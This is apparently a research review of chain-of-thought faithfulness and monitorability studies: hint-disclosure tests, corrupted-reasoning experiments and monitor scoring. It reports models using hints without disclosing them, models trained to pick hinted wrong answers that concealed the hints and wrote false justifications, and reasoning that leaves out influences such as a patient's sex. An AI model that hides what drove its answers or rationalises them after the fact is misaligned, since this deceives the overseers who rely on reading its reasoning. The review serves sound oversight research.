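Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, and they have nothing to disclose when they do. Chua and Evans found that this happened about 1 to 5 percent of the time, while hints caused the reasoning models to switch about 10 to 30 percent of the time. Anthropic corrects for it by looking at switches to options that the hint didn't favour. Let *p* be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option and *q* the share that switch to either of the other two. If chance switches land evenly on all the options, *q*/2 of the answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway. The share of switches that the hint caused is then

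$$\alpha = 1-\frac{q}{2p}$$

and the corrected disclosure rate is the observed rate divided by *α*, up to a maximum of 100 percent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the others. Chance would explain about 20 of the 100, so *α* is 0.8. If 20 of the 100 responses disclose the hint, the observed rate is 20 percent and the corrected rate is 25 percent.

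### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

Anthropic tested two reasoning models from early 2025 with six kinds of hint. Some were fairly neutral, such as a person's opinion or a mark beside the favoured option. Others looked like leaked information, such as grading code that contained the answer or a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. The hinted option was right in some cases and wrong in others.

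Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. But for the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41 percent and R1's was 19 percent.

According to the researchers' forum summary of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, disclosure rates were lower on GPQA than on MMLU, by a relative 44 percent for Claude and 32 percent for R1. If the overall rates are plain averages of the two sets, Claude disclosed about 32 percent of hints on MMLU and 18 percent on GPQA, and R1 disclosed about 46 and 32 percent. These models' accuracy on MMLU was not quite near ceiling. In *Lie to Me*, a later version of R1 correctly answered 90 percent of MMLU questions and 82 percent of those in GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset.

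Anthropic expected that a model trained to rely more on its reasoning would disclose hints more often. It trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers. The disclosure rate rose by a relative 63 percent on MMLU and 41 percent on GPQA, but levelled off at 28 percent and 20 percent respectively.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they disclosed the hints less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote arguments for why the wrong answer was right.

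### Later measurements

These models are now history, and later studies have not reproduced R1's disclosure rate. The table shows how widely it varies.

| Study | Hint | R1's disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Black square beside the favoured option | 25% |
| Anthropic | Average of six kinds | 39% |
| *Lie to Me* | Five kinds, worded more explicitly | 75% |

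The choice of hint explains part of the range. *Lie to Me* tested 12 open-weight models, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers, and recorded 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer. The models disclosed 79 percent of the hints that mentioned unauthorised access but only 36 percent of those that cited an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Disclosure also ranged from 40 to 90 percent between models, with no clear relation to their size.

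The measured disclosure rate also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 70 percent of the switched answers, while a combination of keyword matching and three other judge models found it in 83 percent. For hints based on a professor's opinion, the rates were 54 and 97 percent, respectively. Keyword matching counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 looked for signs that the model had relied on the professor's view.

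Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) repeated Anthropic's test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. People designed nearly all of the study, and an automated research system ran the experiments. Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports released with its models, had said that new models hardly use hints any more, which would leave nothing to measure. Redwood found that every model still followed hints, though newer Claude models followed wrong ones less often than the two Anthropic had tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's opinion but often followed leaked grading code.

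The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely disclosed doing so. However, the newest closed models reveal only a summary of their reasoning, which might omit a hint that appears in the full reasoning. A rough keyword count in *Lie to Me* suggests that the choice of text can matter a lot, since the models mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of their reasoning traces but in only 29 percent of the answers shown to the user.

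Redwood Research also found that R1 disclosed hints far more often than Anthropic had reported. When Claude 3 Opus, an older judge, assessed the same R1 transcripts, the measured rate fell close to Anthropic's figure. Without a reliable human reading of the transcripts, nobody can say which judge was right, so the figures of 25 and 39 percent are hard to interpret on their own.

Using one judge for both question sets removes some of this uncertainty, but the drop on GPQA could still come partly from the judge. Anthropic found that responses that didn't disclose the hint were substantially longer on average than those that did, and took this to mean that the models weren't just being brief. A judge that misses mentions in long responses would produce the same pattern. It would also find less disclosure on hard questions if they lead to longer reasoning.

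### Right hints, wrong hints and chance

A hint that points to the right answer can only change a wrong answer, and accurate models give few wrong answers. For most of the models in Redwood's study, only 14 to 63 MMLU questions could be used to test correct hints. Nearly every question can be used to test incorrect hints, so high accuracy limits tests of correct hints far more.

All thirty models disclosed right hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from chance switches, which are changes of answer that the hint didn't cause. Anthropic's correction underestimates these when the hint is right, because it assumes they are spread evenly over the options, whereas a capable model that reconsiders a question tends to move towards the right answer. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the GPQA Diamond questions twice without any hint, the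 model correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions it had got wrong the first time. If a right hint is present, the evaluator may count an answer the model worked out itself as an undisclosed use of the hint.

Redwood retested each model without hints on the questions it had missed, for five attempts in all, and dropped any question the model ever got right. This removed about 41 percent of the questions and cut the median gap from 34 to 19 points. The remaining gap may exist because a model that follows a correct hint can usually find a sound argument for the answer and leave the hint out of its reasoning, while a wrong answer is harder to justify without saying where it came from.

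The mix of right and wrong hints could also explain some of the drop in disclosure from MMLU to GPQA. Suppose a model discloses 50 percent of the wrong hints it follows and 20 percent of the right ones, on both easy and hard questions. If right hints make up a quarter of the hints it follows on the easy set, overall disclosure is 42.5 percent. If they make up half on the hard set, because the model makes more mistakes there, disclosure is 35 percent. The model would seem to disclose less on hard questions even though it treated each kind of hint the same way on both sets. A test that used only wrong hints, or reported the two kinds separately, would avoid this problem.

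### Hints that need working out

METR suspected that Anthropic's hints were too simple to need any written reasoning, because a model can copy a letter from the prompt without writing anything about it. METR therefore designed hints that a model would have to work out.

The questions were 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing among four options. For each model, METR kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. If the model then solved one when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

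METR wrote 131 hints, which it calls clues. Some stated the answer outright, while others required the model to count characters or solve a small puzzle. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR asked the model for each clue's answer with no reasoning allowed. It counted a clue as needing reasoning if the model gave the right answer at most 1 percent of the time. Every model could immediately read the answer off the three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier test.

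METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. Of 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, it found only three (0.014 percent) in which a model plausibly hid its use of the clue, and even in those the model may have solved the problem without it. The 95 percent Wilson interval is 0.005 to 0.04 percent if the runs were independent, but many shared the same clue, so the true uncertainty is larger.

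METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's. A response passed if it acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For example, if the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, a model that claims to have seen the numbers in a dream and then works out that the answer is 23 passes, even though it lies about where the numbers came from. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, models often failed even on the hard clues.

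For many purposes the looser standard is enough, because a model's reasoning can reveal that it used a clue. METR asked another model to judge from the reasoning alone whether a clue had played a part. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It still caught about 99 percent when the model could understand the clues immediately. The detector's task may have been easier than real monitoring, since the model couldn't solve the problems in the runs with clues but could solve those in the runs without them.

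The setup may also have made the models more likely to disclose the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR added a prompt that pushed the models to use them. A model told to use a clue has less reason to conceal it than one that has found a forbidden answer key.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compared simple and complex hints on eleven models, using 60 GPQA questions for each. With simple hints, models chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it when there was no hint. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, or about three questions in 60, which chance could explain. This small difference doesn't by itself show that models are more open about complex hints, because a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose.

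### Hard questions and hard hints

Anthropic used simple hints and varied the difficulty of the questions, while METR used questions that were too hard for the models and varied the difficulty of the hints. Both results can be true because question difficulty and hint difficulty affect a model differently.

Models are less sure of their answers to harder questions, so they rely more on any help in the prompt. Redwood found that almost all of the thirty models it tested followed wrong hints more often on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU. But copying a hint is just as easy on a hard question, so the model has no more need to write about it.

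A model has to work out a harder hint before using it. If it can't do that internally, it has to write out the steps, where a reader can see them.

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) varied the hints on a single set of questions. They gave two older models 100 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, each with an answer attributed to a professor. The hint either stated the number or gave an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate. The table shows the results when the hint was correct.

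| Hint | Gemini 2.0 Flash: accuracy | Mentions hint | GPT-4o: accuracy | Mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | – | 18% | – |
| The answer itself | 94% | 0% | 48% | 4% |
| Expression with two operations | 75% | 78% | 26% | 14% |
| Expression with four operations | 74% | 76% | 24% | 13% |

Gemini's accuracy rose by 26 points when the professor stated the answer, and none of its responses mentioned the hint. When the professor gave an expression, accuracy rose by only 6 or 7 points, but about three quarters of Gemini's responses mentioned the hint. GPT-4o's responses mentioned the expressions much less often, probably because it seldom used them. The rates of mentioning hints cover all usable responses, including those in which the hint had no effect, so they aren't comparable with the disclosure rates above.

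Two studies of what written reasoning contributes to the answer support this explanation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how early R1's answer could be predicted from its internal activity with how early a reader could identify it from the text. On MMLU, the internal activity revealed the answer well before the text did, which suggests that much of the reasoning was for show. On GPQA Diamond, the two revealed it at almost the same pace. The study's measure of this gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where zero means the same pace.

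R1 therefore seems to need its written reasoning more on GPQA than on MMLU, but it disclosed fewer hints there. This makes sense if it needs the reasoning to solve the question but not to copy the hinted letter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a simple hint can leave the reasoning with no effect on the answer. In a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses with at least one step that mattered to the answer fell from 58 percent without a hint to 15 percent with one.

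METR concludes from the same distinction that a model planning a sabotage would probably have to write down some of the many steps involved. Favouring one job applicant over another because of their background takes hardly any steps, so it may not appear in the model's written reasoning.

### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) object that written reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit a factor that influenced that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, they had Qwen3-8B sort patients into ten thyroid conditions using 22 details, such as age, sex, medication and laboratory results.

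To test a detail, the researchers removed the sentence containing it and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis. They sampled at least 1,000 responses with the sentence and 1,000 without it. Let *p*<sub>with</sub> and *p*<sub>without</sub> be the shares that were right. The share of right answers that the detail must have influenced is at least

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

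For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME was 18 percent without a hint and 48 percent when the professor stated the answer, so the hint influenced at least 63 percent of its right answers. The share could be higher, because the hint may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached without it.

The researchers then kept only the patients for whom the model needed written reasoning, meaning it gave the right diagnosis less than 1 percent of the time when forced to answer at once. They also required the detail to change the success rate by more than 8 points. Among these patients, sex influenced at least 19 percent of right answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never used either detail in its written reasoning. Repeating the patient's sex at the start of the response didn't count as disclosure,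 since models often copy out all the details before they begin.

A judge model read the responses. For each apparent failure, the researchers read ten responses in which the judge had found no use of the detail, and they agreed with the judge every time. Responses also mostly did not mention sex and age in a second medical dataset with 48 possible diagnoses.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was needed only for other parts of the diagnosis, with the patient's sex affecting the answer only at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail and stopped it where the model settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and measured how far the answer moved. The effect was only about 7 percent of the total for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning,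 even though the text hardly ever revealed it.

This is compatible with METR's results, because METR's hard clues required several steps of work on the clue itself, while a patient's sex can slightly shift many steps of a diagnosis without being the subject of any of them. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning is a reliable guide to an influence only when the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it.

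Their evidence comes from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their score also has no penalty for false disclosure, so a model that called every detail important would get full marks. But the method has an advantage when models get almost every answer right, because its informative cases are right answers. The method requires a task that the model can't do without written reasoning. When the researchers ran their analysis on MMLU questions with hints, no case qualified, because the model could choose the hinted option without reasoning.

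### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning without the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Besides the repeated sampling described earlier, they also tested whether such reasoning still affects the answer. One method was to train the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and see whether its answer changed. For one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the responses they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten, although the hint test had classed all the tested responses as unfaithful.

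They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. They gave the model the original question without the hint, along with reasoning it had written when the hint was present. This reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability after reasoning written without a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability was higher after the hinted reasoning for all three small models on all three question sets, so the hint had shaped the reasoning, which then helped produce the answer. Results for other hints and larger models were more mixed. For Qwen3 32B, reasoning written under a metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

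Their judge was poor at detecting disclosure. Only 36 percent of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. It could still agree with human readers on 80 percent of responses because disclosure was rare and the judge was usually right to report none. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests of whether the reasoning mattered on responses that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions didn't change.

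The objection succeeds against the claim that reasoning is only for show when it omits a hint, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on the reasoning to find out what influenced an answer. Bürger and colleagues also found an influence that worked through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. They count this as a monitoring failure because a reader would not have learned that the patient's sex mattered.

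Some responses give a false reason as well as omitting the hint. For example, the model that switched to Hohokam never mentioned the professor, and the reason it gave was false because the temple-mound builders were the Mississippians. A monitor that knew the subject could catch that mistake, but it couldn't tell from the text that the professor's opinion had caused it.

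## Corrupted reasoning steps on easy and hard tasks

Evaluators can also test written reasoning by inserting an error and checking whether the final answer reflects it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this on tests of varying difficulty and found that models followed the error more often on tests that were harder for them.

The method starts from questions the model answered correctly, so high accuracy doesn't reduce the number of informative cases. A model that gets 980 of 1,000 questions right could supply up to 980. But when accuracy is near 100%, an unchanged answer is hard to interpret.

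### Changing one step

Jia and Mu have the model answer a question step by step. If the response is right and has at least three steps, they change one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue from there. If they asked for the answer in a new message instead, the model could more easily go back to the question and start again.

Suppose a woman has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the model's original step is 5 + 3 = 8. Jia and Mu change the step so that she buys 7 more and has 12. The model might ignore the change and continue with 8 apples, correct the error by pointing out that the problem says 3, or follow the error and answer 12.

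On GSM8K, the edits changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of tasks such as logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, the edits inserted false claims. One kind of claim confidently gave a wrong option as the answer, and another ruled out the right one.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024. They cover 21,238 continuations from about 7,700 questions.

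| Test | Accuracy | Followed | Ignored | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 36.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% |

### Separating difficulty from the type of edit

These figures alone can't show that difficulty caused the increase, because GSM8K was both the easiest test and the only one with numerical edits. If models recover more easily from a changed number than from a false claim, the same pattern could appear even if difficulty had no effect.

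Jia and Mu therefore made text edits to GSM8K problems and numerical edits to multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks. With the original results, they then had both types of edit on an easy task and a hard task. The table shows how often Gemma followed the error.

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

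Numerical edits misled Gemma 16 times as often on the harder task as on the easier one, and text edits about three times as often. Adding one to a number misled Gemma about as often as doubling it, so the size of the numerical error hardly mattered.

The type of edit also matters. On multistep arithmetic, numerical edits were followed 46 percentage points more often than text edits. The effect was reversed on four MMLU subjects that involve mathematics or logic. Gemma followed numerical edits 7 to 19 percent of the time in those subjects, and text edits 41 to 52 percent of the time in the three with published figures for text edits. Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number misleads a model only when the task is arithmetic.

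In a regression over 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8 percent. This split understates the role of the edit, because the hardest level contained only numerical edits to multistep arithmetic, so the regression attributed the 46-point effect to difficulty. When Jia and Mu merged that level with the rest of BBH, difficulty still accounted for 97.1 percent, but numerical edits to hard tasks made up only 7 percent of the data, too little for even a large effect to explain much of the variation.

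### The spread across MMLU subjects

MMLU allows a comparison across subjects with the same format and types of edit. Across 29 subjects, the rate at which Gemma followed errors ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93 percent, to 53.7 percent in global facts. In college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36 percent, the rate was 52.2 percent. Jia and Mu consider this sevenfold spread their cleanest evidence. However, the 53.7 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from 54 continuations, which probably represent only about 20 questions, since MMLU questions supplied about three continuations each on average.

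Guessing may explain part of the spread. Jia and Mu kept only the questions Gemma got right, but some right answers on a four-option test are lucky guesses. If a model that doesn't know the answer chooses evenly among the options, it makes one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. At accuracy *a*, the share of right answers that are guesses is then

$$\frac{1-a}{3a}$$

This comes to 2.5 percent for high-school psychology and 59 percent for college mathematics. If a model guessed its answer, a confident claim that another option is right can easily change it. Jia and Mu argue that keeping only right answers biases every difficulty level in the same direction, but by this estimate the bias is far larger for hard subjects.

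Lucky guesses can't explain the arithmetic results, because those questions aren't multiple choice. Another possibility is that any disturbance to its reasoning can make a model fail a hard problem. Testing harmless changes to the same steps would show how often this happens. Disturbance alone is probably not the main cause, since text edits also disturb the reasoning and misled Gemma on only 18.6 percent of the multistep arithmetic continuations.

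### Two other models

Jia and Mu repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, a small model trained for reasoning. The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

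Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and followed more errors on each, which supports the idea that how hard a task is for the particular model matters. Llama followed about 12 percent of the numerical edits on GSM8K and about 78 percent on multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu learned little about Llama from the text edits on GSM8K, because it usually took the inserted claim as the final answer and stopped writing.

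The DeepSeek model's rates varied much less with difficulty. The model was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K, so MMLU was the easier test for it, and its lower rate there is what Jia and Mu's theory predicts, although they describe it as a departure from the pattern. The level of the rates doesn't fit a simple rule. The DeepSeek model followed 16.8 percent of errors on BBH at 20 percent accuracy, while Gemma followed 40.9 percent at 58 percent accuracy.

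Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to check its work. Another possible explanation is that the edits were in the solution the model writes after its long reasoning, by which point it may already have settled on an answer.

### How reliable the labels are

Another model, Claude Haiku, sorted most of the continuations that simple rules could not classify. Its prompt didn't affect the share labelled "followed", because that label depends on a wrong final answer. But the prompt strongly affected how the remaining continuations were split between "ignored" and "corrected". Across four versions of the prompt, the share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4 to 89 percent.

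The judge and the human labellers disagreed mainly about responses in which the model used the right value without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu's original prompt allowed the judge to count these as corrections, but the two people who labelled 500 continuations mostly labelled them as ignoring the error. They reclassified 86 of the 119 continuations that the judge had labelled as corrected, so the 36.3 percent correction rate on MMLU is probably much too high.

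The human check also revealed a scoring fault. On BBH, 14 of 35 continuations labelled "followed" had reached the right answer, but the software misread it, usually by picking up a stray letter A. When people labelled a small random sample, the BBH rate fell from 44 to 24 percent (6 of 25 continuations). The MMLU rate was 15 percent (4 of 27), and the gap between the two could easily be due to chance. The fault doesn't affect multistep arithmetic, where the answers are numbers, and the check found no such errors on MMLU.

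The strongest evidence is the contrast between GSM8K and multistep arithmetic, along with the part of the MMLU spread that guessing doesn't explain. This evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, which are far behind today's best. None of the three models scored near the ceiling on any test, and Gemma's accuracy was just under 95 percent even on its best MMLU subjects.

### Earlier tests of whether reasoning matters

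An older study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), did include a near-ceiling task. The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue, much as Jia and Mu did later. Each score in the table is roughly the average share of answers that differed from the original. A score of 0 means the interventions never changed the answer.

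| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cutting reasoning short | Adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The first test can hardly give a high score near the ceiling. If a model's accuracy is *a*<sub>0</sub> without reasoning and *a*<sub>1</sub> with it, two different answers to the same question can't both be right, so the share of answers that differ is at most

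$$(1-a_0)+(1-a_1)$$

For ARC Easy this limit is 8 percent, even if the model used its reasoning on every question. Adding a mistake has no such limit, because it can turn any right answer into a wrong one. ARC Easy also had the lowest score on that test, which is better evidence that the model made little use of its reasoning there.

Lanham and colleagues also varied difficulty within one kind of task by asking models of several sizes to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, with and without written reasoning. For a given model size, the two answers matched more often on easier sums, and they matched more often for larger models. Written reasoning therefore made less difference when the task was easy for the model. But a model that can add the numbers without written reasoning will give the right answer both ways, so this result shows that it didn't need the reasoning and doesn't show whether it would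 have ignored a mistake in it.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found another problem with this comparison. A weak model that favours one answer option may give the same answer with and without reasoning, and so seem to ignore its reasoning. After the researchers corrected for such preferences, small models appeared to rely on their reasoning much more. The corrected measure was also strongly correlated with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74), which casts doubt on whether it measures faithfulness separately from accuracy.

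Later work shows that some models still depend on their written reasoning on easy tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. On GSM8K, removing a step changed R1's answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. It changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54 percent of the time, although that model got 92 percent of the problems right.

The contrast between easy and hard tests also varies among larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, the gap between R1's internal activity and its text almost disappeared on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, the gap fell by only about half, from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

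### Affecting the answer and describing its causes

Whether reasoning affects an answer is a separate question from whether it accurately describes the answer's causes. A pupil working through a long problem needs her notes, and a slip in them will probably spoil her answer, but they may leave out the hunch that led her to choose one method over another. She doesn't need notes to add 5 and 3, but if she writes some, they may describe exactly what she did.

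Jia and Mu's test measures only whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, as they acknowledge. They nevertheless conclude that reasoning on easy tasks gives a monitor no information. That doesn't follow, because when a model ignores a corrupted step, its original reasoning may still have been an accurate account of how it reached the answer. Whether the reasoning is useful to a monitor needs a separate test.

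*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 responses from four models. They looked for gaps or contradictions in the argument, and for signs that the model had justified its answer after choosing it, such as discussing only the evidence for that answer. On LogiQA, they judged 18 percent of responses to easy questions unfaithful, compared with 38 percent for hard ones. Hint tests likewise found that models disclosed their use of hints less often on GPQA than on MMLU, which is easier.

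This suggests that reasoning can matter more on hard questions while describing the causes of the answer less accurately. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because the experts couldn't observe what produced an answer. Their labels depend on how the text reads, and a skipped step may reflect poor explanation rather than a hidden cause. Shen and colleagues also don't define easy and hard. They say very easy questions raise the rate too, because models justify obvious answers after the fact, but the two figures don't show this.

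Wrong answers may account for much of the increase. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed the released data, in which the experts had labelled 14 percent of responses with right answers and 45 percent of those with wrong answers as unfaithful. If these rates were the same on easy and hard questions, 17 percent of responses would be unfaithful on a test with 90 percent accuracy, and 29 percent on one with 50 percent accuracy. The experts may also have judged reasoning more harshly when they could see that it led to a wrong answer.

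Angdembay and colleagues then compared the human labels with a measure of whether reasoning affects the answer, which is computed by removing each step in turn and recording how much the probability of the model's answer changes. Responses that people labeled faithful scored lower than those labeled unfaithful, the opposite of what would be expected if the measure captured faithfulness as people judge it. Its AUROC for telling faithful from unfaithful responses was 0.35, well below chance. The AUROC was 0.33 among right answers and no better than chance among wrong ones.

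Their explanation is that removing a step changes little when a model has really solved a problem, because it can work out the answer again, but changes a lot when the model needed the argument it built to reach its answer. People nonetheless judge the response from the model that really solved the problem to be more faithful.

In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that written reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy most on questions that models usually failed without it. It hardly helped on the easiest questions, where there was little room for improvement. In 17 of 50 responses to ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, the model wrote wrong reasoning and then gave the right answer. Li and colleagues traced this to facts in the question that the model had used but left out of its written reasoning. On GSM8K, they found only one such response in 50.

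## Monitorability tests on MATH, GPQA and AIME

OpenAI's monitorability tests, some of which it has published, directly measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI said it would report its future models' results on them. In August 2026, outside researchers ran several of the published tests on smaller open models. On MATH, where the models were right more than nine times in ten, the researchers could use hardly any questions.

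### Why questions with weak hints have to go

In many of the tests, the model answers each question repeatedly, with and without a hint, and a monitor judges from each response whether the hint influenced the answer.

Suppose a model chooses option B in 30 percent of its responses, and in 60 percent when the prompt contains a hint favouring B. Nobody can tell which of the B answers the hint caused, because the model would have chosen B in some of those responses anyway. But by the lower bound that Bürger and colleagues used, the hint must have caused at least half of them, since (60 − 30)/60 = 0.5. If *R* is this lower bound, the monitor's sensitivity is

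$$\min\left(\frac{\text{share of hinted answers flagged}}{R},\;1\right)$$

In this example, the monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags half of the B answers, whichever half it picks.

If the hint raises the share of B answers only from 30 to 31 percent, *R* is 1/31. In 100 responses, the monitor has to flag only one of the 31 B answers. A monitor that flagged 5 percent of all responses at random would get an overall score (sensitivity times specificity) of about 0.10 on the first question and, given enough responses, 0.95 on this one. A test full of such questions would make almost any model look monitorable, so Guan and colleagues discard questions on which the hint has too little effect.

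*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* is more exposed to this problem because its filter is looser. Its score also leaves out specificity, so a monitor that flagged every response would get a perfect score.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which the company Reflection used when it applied OpenAI's tests to its open-weight model Beam. For each question, Reflection collected 30 responses with the hint and 30 without. It used 18 of each, chosen at random, to decide whether to keep the question, and the other 12 of each to compute the score. It kept a question only if the hint raised the share of responses that gave the hinted answer by more than 1.96 standard errors.

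This rule is hard to meet with 18 responses. If the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, it must give that answer at least 4 times out of 18 with the hint for the question to pass. A question on which the hint raises the true rate from 30 to 60 percent would pass only about half the time.

Reflection used separate responses for filtering and scoring because a question is more likely to pass the filter when chance has exaggerated the hint's effect. Using the same responses for both would tend to make *R* too high and penalize the monitor for failing to detect influence that didn't exist.

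The method does not count any influence that leaves the answer unchanged. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explicitly counts an outcome as caused by the hint only if it would not have occurred without the hint. This would exclude cases where a model considers a hint and rejects it, or uses it to confirm an answer it would have given anyway. When a model already knows most of the answers, much of a hint's influence may take these forms.

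### How many questions survived

The outside researchers tested three models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen models on R1's output. They repeated the filtering 100 times, each time drawing a new sample from the responses they had collected. The table shows how many questions remained after filtering and the accuracies DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Test | Model size | Published accuracy | Average share surviving | Always survived | Sometimes survived | Never survived |
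|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 7B | 92.8% | 5% | 2 | 61 | 437 |
| | 14B | 93.9% | 3% | 4 | 35 | 461 |
| | 32B | 94.3% | 3% | 6 | 33 | 461 |
| GPQA (445 questions) | 7B | 49.1% | 17% | 24 | 169 | 252 |
| | 14B | 59.1% | 16% | 31 | 126 | 288 |
| | 32B | 62.1% | 16% | 26 | 130 | 289 |
| AIME (90 questions) | 7B | 55.5% | 20% | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| | 14B | 69.7% | 19% | 7 | 21 | 62 |
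| | 32B | 72.6% | 24% | 15 | 15 | 60 |

The accuracies apply only roughly to the hint tests, because DeepSeek measured them on the Diamond subset of GPQA and on only the 2024 AIME.

On average, 15 to 25 of the 500 MATH questions (3 to 5 percent) remained, about as many as the 17 to 22 left from the 90 AIME problems. The MATH share is below Guan and colleagues' 10 percent cut-off, so none of these three models would receive a score on MATH.

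This is probably because a hint, right or wrong, can change little when the model already knows the answer. That is an inference from the two sets of figures, since the researchers didn't compare how often questions survived when the models knew the answer and when they didn't.

Accuracy is not the only factor. All three models were more accurate on AIME than on GPQA, yet a slightly larger share of questions survived on AIME. The format may matter. A model that is unsure on a multiple-choice test like GPQA will often pick the hinted option by chance, which makes the hint's own effect harder to detect. Such chance matches are unlikely on AIME because the answers are numbers the model has to produce itself.

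A more persuasive hint would save more questions, but a hint that strongly affects one model may barely affect another.

### Different models, different questions

The filter depends on each model's responses, so two models that take the same test are scored on different questions. A gap between their scores may then reflect which questions the filter kept rather than how the models reason.

Even a single model's score is based on a set of questions that changes between rounds. For the 7B model on MATH, about 25 questions survived in a typical round, but only two survived in every round. The other 23 or so came from a pool of 61.

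An evaluator could limit the comparison to questions that survived for every model. But if these questions also had to survive in every round, at most 2 would remain on MATH, 7 on AIME and 24 on GPQA.

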